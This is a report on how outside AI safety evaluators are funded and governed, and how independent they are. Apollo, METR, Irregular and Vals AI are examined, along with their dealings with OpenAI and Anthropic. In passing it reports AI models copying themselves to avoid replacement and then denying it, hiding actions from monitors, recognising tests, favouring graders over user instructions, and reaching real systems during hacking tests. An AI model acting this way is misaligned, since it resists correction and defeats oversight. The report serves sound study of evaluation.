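In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers which outsiders had tested a model for dangerous abilities before its release. OpenAI said that METR, Irregular and Apollo had each tested o3 for the risks it usually studies, and that METR had also checked whether the model took shortcuts to get high scores. The American and British government institutes had tested o3 too, mainly for hacking and biological or chemical risks.

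OpenAI added that "in some instances we paid private consultants", but did not name them or give any sums. That is too little detail to check whether paid testers write more favourable reports than unpaid ones. Other developers disclosed even less. Elon Musk's xAI had commissioned no outside tests before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered that it had commissioned outside tests, but explained that it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name.

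OpenAI's testers need approval to publish results from tests done before a release, which are the only results that could have changed the launch decision. They can publish tests of the public version without permission. OpenAI shows testers its summaries of their work in advance but keeps "the final say" over what goes into the system card.

The survey also asked whether developers keep records of what outsiders type into their models. OpenAI said it could avoid this on request, except with some new models for which it wasn't technically possible. Record-keeping matters financially to an organisation such as SecureBio, which licenses its tests, because a developer with a copy of the questions might have less reason to buy them.

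Anthropic also names testers in its disclosures. According to *SecureBio*, an online summary of parts of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the tester SecureBio helped develop several of the biological tests. It built one set of long virology tasks with the consulting firm Deloitte and another company, Signature Science. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that would get past DNA manufacturers' checks. The summary doesn't mention who paid for the work.

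Developers can influence how evaluators test as well as what they publish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is mostly good advice, since a model with poor tools will look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI also suggests using Codex as a common set-up for comparing models from different developers, which is more questionable because OpenAI's models may be better suited to Codex.

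OpenAI has also given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. In one Apollo test, GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the comparison runs. That suspicion is a reason to doubt the reassuring result, and an evaluator that could see only the answers would have missed it.

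### Anthropic pays Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as an embedded evaluator. Faculty's staff would test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying Faculty directly because of "the importance and urgency of this work", according to CNBC.

Anthropic still thought that pooled or government money should eventually replace direct payment. Until then, a developer that needs an evaluator right away has to pay one or find one that can fund the work itself, as METR can.

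Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year from each, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. The money is for AI safety in general, though, and it is unclear how much will pay for evaluation.

Accenture was already a major business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form a joint business group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment. The partners would also sell a joint product to heads of technology, design services for banks, hospitals and governments, and invest in a centre to develop more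 of them. TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* reports that the deal runs for three years and that Accenture declined to discuss its price.

Accenture therefore makes money by persuading other companies to use the models that Faculty evaluates. If Faculty reported that Claude could not be trusted with a bank's computer systems, it would be warning customers of Accenture, its parent company, about a product that Accenture promotes. The partnership will come up for renewal around the end of 2028, less than halfway through the five years of safety spending.

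In Accenture's favour, it doesn't need Anthropic's evaluation fee to survive, whereas a nonprofit with 20 employees might. It can also supply staff quickly, and clients in regulated industries would have good reason to be angry if it hid a serious fault. There is no evidence that anyone has pressed Faculty to soften a finding.

Even so, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists four things Anthropic expects of embedded evaluation. Evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behaviour during a test. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, the freedom to publish, and independence, which means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. A joint business group looks like both financial and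 operational dependence, even if Accenture is large enough to manage without it.

The evaluators who signed the open letter oppose evaluators having other significant business with developers, so they would presumably exclude Accenture altogether. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from work on that developer, but such a rule doesn't help when the whole firm has the interest.

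Anthropic explains why it wants evaluators in its offices by comparing them to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

### Three levels of access at Anthropic

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that embedded staff might take secrets to a competitor.

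One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would be expensive for a small evaluator, which would have to keep a separate team for each developer or give up a client. Accenture would find the extra staff more easily.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

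On 15 October, Anthropic announced a system with three levels, which Reuters describes as follows.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval; evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

METR was the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio was at the first, although it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and helped to build the company's biological tests, so previous work evidently doesn't guarantee the right to publish freely. SecureBio's new task was to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that it would consider better terms afterwards, so SecureBio has to judge a company that will soon decide whether to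 raise its level.

Anthropic did not give Faculty the same rights as METR either. It described all its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Faculty, the embedded evaluator that Anthropic pays, has less freedom to publish than METR, which covers its own costs. Payment may not be the reason, since METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year and had a reputation that could benefit Anthropic.

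### The October dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

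Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would then cut corners on safety in private. He also wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise of "employee-like access", nobody had a good answer.

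OpenAI disputed the two men's account of the dismissals. It said that work with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety efforts, citing its collaboration with METR and Redwood, and that it was finalising contracts with more assessors.

The public statements don't establish what the researchers shared or whether they had permission, so it would be rash to take either side's word. Both could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule on confidential information, and the rule may have been too strict for evaluators to do their work. A company can't let each employee decide which secrets to give away. But Mowshowitz points out that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from talking to evaluators. An evaluator can't easily detect this effect, because it doesn't know what people would otherwise have told it.

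### OpenAI's contracts in November

OpenAI told Reuters in October that it did not want the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said it would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms were better than those of a pilot that summer, in which METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, but they could still reveal that agents might have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitors.

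At least two of the four assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November, METR and Transluce, take no fee. METR will look for bad behaviour in one large training run, though Mother Jones says it had proposed a broader task. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

Goodfire's work looks most like ordinary consulting. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training and help OpenAI fix problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An evaluator whose shareholders could profit from a sale to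 its client has a conflict of interest that a rule about fees would not cover.

Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, responded to such criticism by saying the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Both descriptions can be accurate, because an evaluator can have access to a model without learning how managers responded to a warning about it.

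### Apollo's principles and the terms it accepted

In late September, Apollo Research described what it thought embedded evaluation required. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It said evaluators therefore needed ongoing access equivalent to an employee's, and that they needed to assess specific safety claims and publish the results.

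Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot at OpenAI that met some of these principles. The terms in the table come from Mowshowitz and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Apollo's principle | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Testing early in development | Access to training data, training records and unfinished versions of models |
| Access equivalent to an employee's | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
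| Persistent access | Six people for four months |
| Assessment of specific claims | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Public reporting | Two reports, with possible redactions |

The access to training is valuable because an outsider testing a finished model can't see what OpenAI rewarded it for. The four claims also make the work easier to judge. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

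The limits on access matter most for the claim about internal use. A single attempt at subversion would disprove it, but Apollo would need to examine almost all of the records to support it. If Apollo can examine only certain models during certain periods, it can say that it found no attempt in those records, which is much weaker than saying that none took place.

OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But details of how OpenAI trains its models are often both valuable secrets and evidence about safety, so OpenAI will often have a legitimate reason to withhold them. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but readers still won't see the missing evidence.

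Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored a warning about a model, Apollo would have to find a record of the warning without access to the company's internal messages, or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

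METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. Employees who remember the October dismissals may prefer not to start such a conversation.

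## Apollo Research: from charity project to company

The Apollo team that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 works for a company with investors and a product to sell. Apollo Research started in 2023 as a charitable project, and its founders thought donors or governments should ideally fund all its work.

### Living on grants

Apollo launched in London in May 2023 with a team of eight. Its fiscal sponsor, the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, allowed it to take donations immediately. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that holds money for a project that has no legal status of its own. The project's finances usually appear only as part of the sponsor's accounts, which makes them harder for outsiders to examine.

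In its launch announcement, Apollo Research said it had enough money to start but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It was paying less than competitive salaries and didn't intend to hire until it had closed that gap. Within a week, it revised its hiring plans and so raised its estimate of how much additional funding it could use from $4–6 million to $7–10 million.

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. This was slightly more than the funding gap, though Apollo may already have been counting on some of it. The foundation later gave another $2,178,700 for general support. The two grants total $3.7 million, less than a quarter of what METR received from The Audacious Project. Apollo also received money in the AI Safety Fund's latest round, but the fund didn't publish the amount.

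Apollo was considering becoming a public benefit corporation when it launched. It said the decision would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that made money and improved safety. It suggested paid audits and tools for studying the inside of models, but warned that trying to maximise profits from them would create "obvious perverse incentives". It expected to leave its sponsor within six to 12 months, but didn't announce the move until January 2026.

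### Why Apollo tests for scheming

Apollo concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argued in 2023 that such deception was a crucial step in many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A scheming model would also undermine other safety tests, because it might behave well only when watched. Apollo expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool any test of behaviour alone, so evaluators would need to examine their internal workings.

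For the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, Apollo Research (2024) built a demonstration in which a model under pressure deceived the person it was working for. TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI's Capacity for Deception* describes a later experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to promote renewable energy at a fictional company and added that nothing else mattered. The model then found a memo saying the company would replace it with a model that had a different goal. In some runs it tried to copy itself over its replacement, and when questioned it pretended not to know what had happened.

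Models tried to copy themselves in 0.3% to 10% of runs, depending on the model. Some also behaved deceptively in about 1% of cases even when they had not been told that nothing else mattered. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said Apollo did not claim the scenarios were realistic. The experiment was evidence that models could scheme, but not of how often they would in ordinary use.

Philanthropists have paid for some of this work, and Open Philanthropy specifically mentioned detecting deceptive models in its first grant. Developers pay too. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, published in November 2025, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay "a fair market value". Apollo argues that evaluators should earn proper fees, as their counterparts do in established industries. It doesn't publish its fees.

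Developers have a commercial reason to pay for tests of deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains that the most common failures are simple ones, such as a model pretending to have finished a task. Customers will not want to pay for a model that does this, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. Apollo's subject is therefore easier to sell than most safety research, which helps explain why Apollo thought it could become a business.

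### Joint research with OpenAI

Apollo also does research with developers. Its best-known project with OpenAI measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

They then trained versions of two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. In tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI disclosed that a few serious failures remained and warned that the models might have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

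Apollo could not have done this work alone, because it had no way to retrain o3. OpenAI presented the results on its own website and also said there that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming. That may well have been true, but a developer that publishes joint research can add reassurances to an awkward result.

Some later joint findings were more awkward. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises one project in which models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders as training progressed.

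The collaboration also complicates Apollo's new job inside OpenAI, which includes assessing the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo helped develop a training method against scheming, so if OpenAI used that method on those models, Apollo will be judging some of its own work.

### What changed in January 2026

Apollo Research said it became a company partly because demand for its research and evaluations was growing and it thought it would struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. It planned to increase its research at the same time.

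Other groups have made the same move for more immediate reasons. Luthien, another AI safety nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation in 2026 partly because a start-up programme it had joined accepted only for-profit organisations. It also complained that grants came too slowly for a market where businesses were rapidly adopting coding agents.

A public benefit corporation can sell shares to investors, which a charity cannot. It can also give shares to its staff, which may help Apollo keep people whom developers want to hire. Mikita Balesni, for example, was one of Apollo's founding researchers before he worked at OpenAI. The company can reinvest any profit or pay it to shareholders, while a charity has to use any surplus for its charitable purpose.

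In return, Apollo gives up some advantages of being a charity. Individual donors usually get no tax relief for giving money to a company, and a foundation has to make sure that its grant doesn't just enrich shareholders. Apollo still expects philanthropy to keep paying for part of its governance work and research. It may also disclose less about its finances, since private American companies don't have to file the public tax returns that charities like METR generally do.

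The legal form offers the mission limited protection. OpenAI (2025) describes a public benefit corporation as a company that has to consider the interests of both its shareholders and its mission. The blog post *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission* says the form would let the company raise money on conventional terms. Directors may turn down profitable work for the sake of the mission, but they don't have to. In Delaware, where many such companies are incorporated, only shareholders, and not the public that is supposed to benefit, can sue directors for failing to balance the interests of shareholders and the mission.

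Apollo named its first investors but did not disclose how much they invested, the company's valuation or the size of their stake. The investment firm 50Y led the round, and nine others joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. None of the named investors is an AI developer. Apollo says investors offered more money than it accepted.

The new company also had to buy intellectual property from the nonprofit. A low price would have given investors cheap access to research that donors had paid for, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo published neither the price nor the firm's name, so donors can't judge from the announcement whether the price was fair. Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's future at the time, but it intended to spend the remaining money on the nonprofit's mission, for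 example by supporting research on scheming.

### Illustration: a large customer dislikes a finding

Suppose a developer pays Apollo $300,000 for an evaluation and $3 million a year for monitoring software. Apollo's evaluators find that the developer's new model sometimes tries to switch off its monitors. Before they finish the report, a manager at the developer mentions that the software contract is due for renewal. The table applies the four rules in Apollo's conflict-of-interest policy to this case.

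| Apollo's rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the outcome of the work | Protects the $300,000 fee, but the developer can still decline to renew the software contract |
| No other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Doesn't apply, because the developer is buying a product |
| Nobody with a financial interest in the developer works on the evaluation | Doesn't cover employees' shares in Apollo, which could lose value if the customer left |
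| No work that would misrepresent its results | Forbids a false report, but may not prevent a gentler one |

Apollo published these rules two months before it announced its change from charity project to company, and it may have added rules about product sales since then. The published rules deal with fees and investments much better than with customers' other purchases.

Keeping the product team separate should help, because evaluators who don't know how much a customer spends on software can't worry about losing that money. But both teams ultimately answer to Hobbhahn, who would know the amount. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists him under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product", while someone else heads research.

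The protection designed specifically for the new company is a "mission seat" on its board. In January 2026, Apollo's board had three directors, including one mission director, who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Apollo gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has complained about developers' bargaining power. If the board grows to six, it will have a second mission director.

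In the invented case, Kokotajlo could argue for publishing the finding even if it cost $3 million a year, but the other two directors could outvote him. Two mission directors would still be a minority on a board of six, and Apollo didn't mention a veto in its announcement. He could resign and explain why, which would be a serious threat to a company that depends on trust. But he would first have to know about the problem, and a researcher who softens a paragraph is unlikely to report it to the board.

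Mission directors are better placed to influence large decisions that must go to the board. If a developer offered to buy Apollo, for example, the directors could argue publicly or privately that Apollo would no longer be an outside evaluator. They would also have good grounds to object if investors wanted to abandon unprofitable research on scheming. They still might not be able to stop either decision. Apollo said in January that it was working on further governance mechanisms, and giving mission directors a veto over such decisions would be useful.

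Some evidence suggests that Apollo has continued to report unwelcome results since the announcement. In early 2026, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores that exceeded those of people. However, Foresight Institute's profile of Apollo's chief executive, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models whose system cards feature Apollo's evaluations, although Apollo declined to assess it formally. An evaluator can benefit from association with a well-known model even if it has given no verdict on that model.

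### Selling a monitor for AI agents

Apollo's product is Watcher, which checks the actions of coding agents. Apollo announced it in February in partnership with the networking company Tailscale (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). Apollo says Watcher can detect more than 20 kinds of failure, including deception, disobeying instructions and running dangerous code. Customers can run it on their own computers to keep sensitive records under their control.

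Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* claims that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month for multinational companies and for growing businesses that build agents. That would be substantial use, but Apollo doesn't name the customers there or disclose what they pay. Token volume is also a poor guide to income, because some customers may be paying little or using the product on trial.

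Product sales could make Apollo much less dependent on evaluation fees. Only a few companies develop frontier models, but thousands use coding agents. If banks and software firms paid most of Apollo's costs, it could afford to lose the fees of a developer that disliked its findings.

Whether this works depends on who buys the product. An evaluator with an income of $6 million might get $2.4 million of it, or 40%, from one developer. If it sold another $6 million of software to other businesses, the developer's share of its income would fall to 20%. If the developer bought half of that software instead, its share would rise to 45%.

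Apollo's description of Watcher's users suggests that many are not frontier developers. But when Apollo announced the product team, it said it would focus on companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents before selling to a broader market, and frontier developers fit that description very well. If OpenAI bought a lot of Watcher, Apollo would have the kind of other business with OpenAI that the evaluators' open letter opposed.

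Sales of Watcher also have to produce a profit before they can support evaluations. Apollo raised its investment to build the product and has advertised for product engineers and a manager to lead them. Until Watcher earns more than it costs, Apollo will need fees and donations to fund its evaluations. Investors may also have their own views about where any profit should go.

AI developers are potential competitors of Apollo as well as customers. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review each decide whether the developer's coding agent may take its next action. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* reports that Apollo tried to defeat both systems in pilots in 2026, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's, and is helping OpenAI deal with them.

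This work is useful, and Apollo's experience with Watcher probably helps it do the work better. But if developers' built-in monitors were good enough, fewer customers would need to buy a separate one. Apollo therefore has a commercial reason to find faults in the products it tests, as well as reasons to keep the developers happy. It has since decided to move away from such tests and focus mainly on embedded evaluations.

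A company that sells protection from misbehaving agents benefits when its customers worry about them. Apollo was warning about scheming long before it had anything to sell, so its product, Watcher, probably doesn't explain its views. But Apollo now has a financial reason not to change them. An evaluator in this position could become too lenient with a particular customer and too pessimistic about AI agents in general, and these biases would not cancel out.

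## Irregular and Vals AI: testers funded by venture capital

Apollo raised venture capital to build a product alongside its evaluations. Irregular and Vals AI have raised at least $120 million between them, and their investors expect testing to lead to a much larger business. Irregular tests how well AI models can hack, while Vals tests how well they do the work of lawyers, bankers and other professionals.

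### Irregular's $80 million

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs. In September 2025 the company announced it had raised $80 million. According to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, the American venture firm Sequoia first invested $30 million. A few weeks later Sequoia, Redpoint, Swish Ventures and several individuals invested about $50 million more. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular, describes the money as seed and Series A funding, which are usually a start-up's first two rounds.

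The company had 25 employees at the time. If each cost $330,000 a year, as in the illustration of a 20-person tester, $80 million would have paid for them for almost ten years. Few nonprofits have comparable security. But venture investors want a company to grow rather than make its money last, and Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reports that Irregular had 50 employees by September 2026.

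Irregular checks whether a model can get past antivirus software, map a computer system or carry out an attack without human help. It also tests how well models withstand attackers, and it designs defences for developers. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* claims "millions in annual revenue". The founders told Calcalist that some of this income came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the newspaper also names the British government as a client. Irregular doesn't disclose each customer's share of its revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

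### What a $450 million valuation requires

*Irregular*, an entry in Fundable's start-up database, lists the company's value as $450 million in September 2025. If its annual revenue was $5 million, investors valued it at 90 times that amount.

Irregular would have to be worth about $1.37 billion in 2030 to give those investors a return of 25% a year for five years. They might want that much because many of their other start-ups will fail. At a valuation of ten times revenue, Irregular would need revenue of $137 million a year. To get there from $5 million, its revenue would have to grow by 94% a year, almost doubling every year. The required growth falls to 72% a year if Irregular earned $9 million in 2025, and rises to 133% if it earned $2 million. The real target is probably higher, because a growing start-up usually sells more shares, which reduces the earlier investors' stake.

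Irregular could hardly earn $137 million from model testing alone. The 20-person tester in the earlier illustration would have to charge $1.1 million per evaluation to cover its costs from fees. At that price, Irregular would need to sell about 125 evaluations a year. If five developers bought equal numbers, each would have to buy one about every two weeks.

Globes reported in September 2026 that Irregular was raising money at a higher valuation of $1.5 billion. The round, led by the venture firms Thrive Capital and Greenoaks, was not yet final. At that valuation, and on the same assumptions, Irregular would need about $460 million a year by 2031, or more than 400 evaluations.

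Investors must therefore expect Irregular to sell something else. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* argues that most businesses are only beginning to adopt AI and that the market for securing it "remains nascent". Sequoia hopes that Irregular's current work will lead to tools for those businesses. It also values Irregular's place inside the developers' laboratories, where its staff can see what new models can do and prepare defences before the models are released.

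Access to unreleased models is therefore product research for Irregular as well as a requirement for its testing. If OpenAI or Anthropic cut off that access, Irregular would lose a fee and some of the early knowledge that makes it attractive to investors.

### Why hacking attracts investors

Irregular's investors can cite many successful companies that sell security tests to ordinary businesses. For example, Horizon3.ai makes software that attacks a customer's systems to find weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *Horizon3.ai hits $2 billion valuation in $250 million funding round* (2026), the company has more than 7,000 customers, and its valuation tripled in just over a year.

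Other companies do similar work. Armadin uses a swarm of AI agents to look for weaknesses as hackers would (Reuters, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*, 2026). Method Security also tests defences by imitating attackers (Stanciuc, *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation*, 2026), and RunSybil's agents try to hack companies' software (Goldman, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*, 2026). Irregular is the only company in the table whose main work is testing AI models.

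| Company | Latest funding round, 2026 | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Armadin | $255.5 million | Over $2.5 billion |
| Horizon3.ai | $250 million | Over $2 billion |
| Irregular | Not final in September | $1.5 billion |
| Method Security | $140 million | $1.4 billion |
| RunSybil | $40 million | Not disclosed |

A bank that hackers break into loses its own money and customers, so it has a good reason to pay for a test. Many businesses must also follow security rules, and Horizon3.ai advertises that it helps them comply with European rules for banks and American rules for hospitals. The results are also easy to understand, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

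Tests for loss of control have far fewer potential buyers. Only a handful of companies build models that might escape human control, and if a model did escape, most of the harm would fall on people who were never the developer's customers. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for these tests than the danger warrants. Tests for social harms face a similar problem, because the company that runs a chatbot decides whether to buy a test, even though the harm from dangerous advice falls on the teenager who receives it.

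Investors in security firms also know how they might get their money back. For example, Kevin Mandia, who founded Armadin, previously sold his security company Mandiant to Google. A venture firm considering a company that tests AI for loss of control would find few such precedents. Apollo's investors have partly avoided this problem by backing a monitoring product that ordinary businesses can use.

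### The commercial effects of the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, models that Irregular was testing reached real computer systems outside its test environment. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Globes also lists Google among the developers that announced such incidents. Irregular accepted some of the blame for a configuration error but said its customers' software set-up had contributed.

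The incidents interrupted Irregular's business. The company paused the evaluations involved, and Anthropic halted all its external cyber evaluations, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Such a halt affects every tester that sells this work to Anthropic, including those that have done nothing wrong.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that it would review its terms for outside testing. The review would cover how testers isolate and monitor models, how they handle passwords, when they must stop a test, and how quickly they must report an incident. It would also cover how OpenAI decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI did not publish finished requirements with the announcement.

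Stricter requirements would make testing more expensive, because someone has to build and monitor the secure systems. Irregular can pay for this with its investors' money, but a nonprofit with four researchers and a one-year grant might have to give up cyber testing. The rules that follow the incidents could therefore strengthen Irregular's position, even though it is the company most closely associated with those incidents.

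Irregular's relationship with OpenAI survived. In its announcement, OpenAI called Irregular a valued partner in the investigation, promised to keep working with it and offered to help with Irregular's planned white paper on running cyber evaluations safely. In September Nevo told Globes that the bad publicity had done no damage, saying "We have deepened our work with the leading labs". He added that Google and OpenAI had become clients. Since Irregular had already named OpenAI as a source of revenue in 2025, he may have meant a new or larger contract.

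Nevo had an incentive to sound positive while his company was raising money, but other evidence supports him. No developer is known to have dropped Irregular, and if the new round closes at a valuation of $1.5 billion, the company's value will have more than tripled in a year. Globes suggests that the reports created interest in the company. The reports had shown that AI models could hack real organisations, which is the danger Irregular warns its customers about.

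It also helps that developers have few specialists to choose from and couldn't assume that another tester would be safer. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no investors, had a similar problem in July, when models it was testing used the internet in ways it had not authorised.

But if a tester can lose control of its clients' models and then raise money at three times its old valuation, it has only a weak market incentive to be careful. Lawsuits might provide a stronger one. Martin notes that it is still unresolved who is legally liable for the damage.

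### Who pays Vals AI?

Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold started Vals after studying computer science at Stanford. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced on 13 August that the company had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Krishnan told CNBC that Vals had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year.

Vals AI's benchmarks imitate paid work. Vals asks models to do legal research rather than pass a law exam. Other tests cover financial analysis, tax, spreadsheets and programming. Practitioners help write the tasks, and software grades the results.

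Krishnan reports that Vals's revenue was eight times its revenue for all of 2025, while its number of customers had doubled. If the two figures cover comparable periods, the average customer was paying about four times as much as before. Vals is therefore growing mainly by selling more to each customer, which could make it more dependent on a few large ones.

Developers are among those customers. Sacra, a market-research firm, reports in its profile *Vals AI* that Vals sells to both businesses and AI laboratories under individually negotiated contracts and publishes no prices. Customers pay for a subscription and for the amount of testing they do. 8VC, an earlier investor, also says in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* (2026) that laboratories use Vals to measure how well their models do real work, and that businesses use it to choose between models.

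Vals sells to AI developers and also ranks developers' models. Which developers pay, and how much, is not public. Krishnan says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have cited Vals' results in documents about their models, but a developer can cite a score without buying anything from Vals.

The comparison with LMArena, which ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, suggests developers' money could be important. LMArena (2026) reports that it sells evaluations to laboratories and businesses, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI use them to improve their models. Within four months of launching this service, it was earning at a rate of more than $30 million a year. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, about 57 times that amount. At the same ratio, Vals' $400 million valuation would correspond to annual revenue of about $7 million, although investors may have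 judged the two companies differently.

Vals has a commercial reason to rank developers honestly, since a bank won't pay for advice on choosing a model if it suspects that developers bought their rankings. This incentive is strongest if businesses, not developers, supply most of Vals's revenue. Vals could show whether they do by publishing the share of its income that comes from companies on its leaderboards.

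Vals AI also sells practice material. For most of its own benchmarks, it keeps one private set of questions for its published scores and licenses another to companies for internal use. It provides statistical evidence that scores on the two sets are correlated. A developer with a licence can therefore measure its progress on questions much like those in the real test, which gives it an advantage over competitors without one. OpenAI had a similar advantage with FrontierMath, though Vals never gives anyone the questions it uses for its rankings.

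*Investing in Vals* (Li, Li et al., 2026) explains why a16z invested. It compares Vals to Moody's and S&P, which rate borrowers for the benefit of lenders. These agencies mostly charge the borrowers they rate, so the comparison is less reassuring than intended.

### Social harm as a sideline

Vals AI tests for some social harms. *Vals Public Sector* describes a study of how nine models responded to simulated teenagers who disclosed a problem, rejected advice or asked for support. In 27.5% of the 648 conversations, the model failed at least one critical safety check. Vals cautions that the study does not measure how often real chatbots cause harm. Another Vals benchmark tests whether models give reliable answers about American food benefits.

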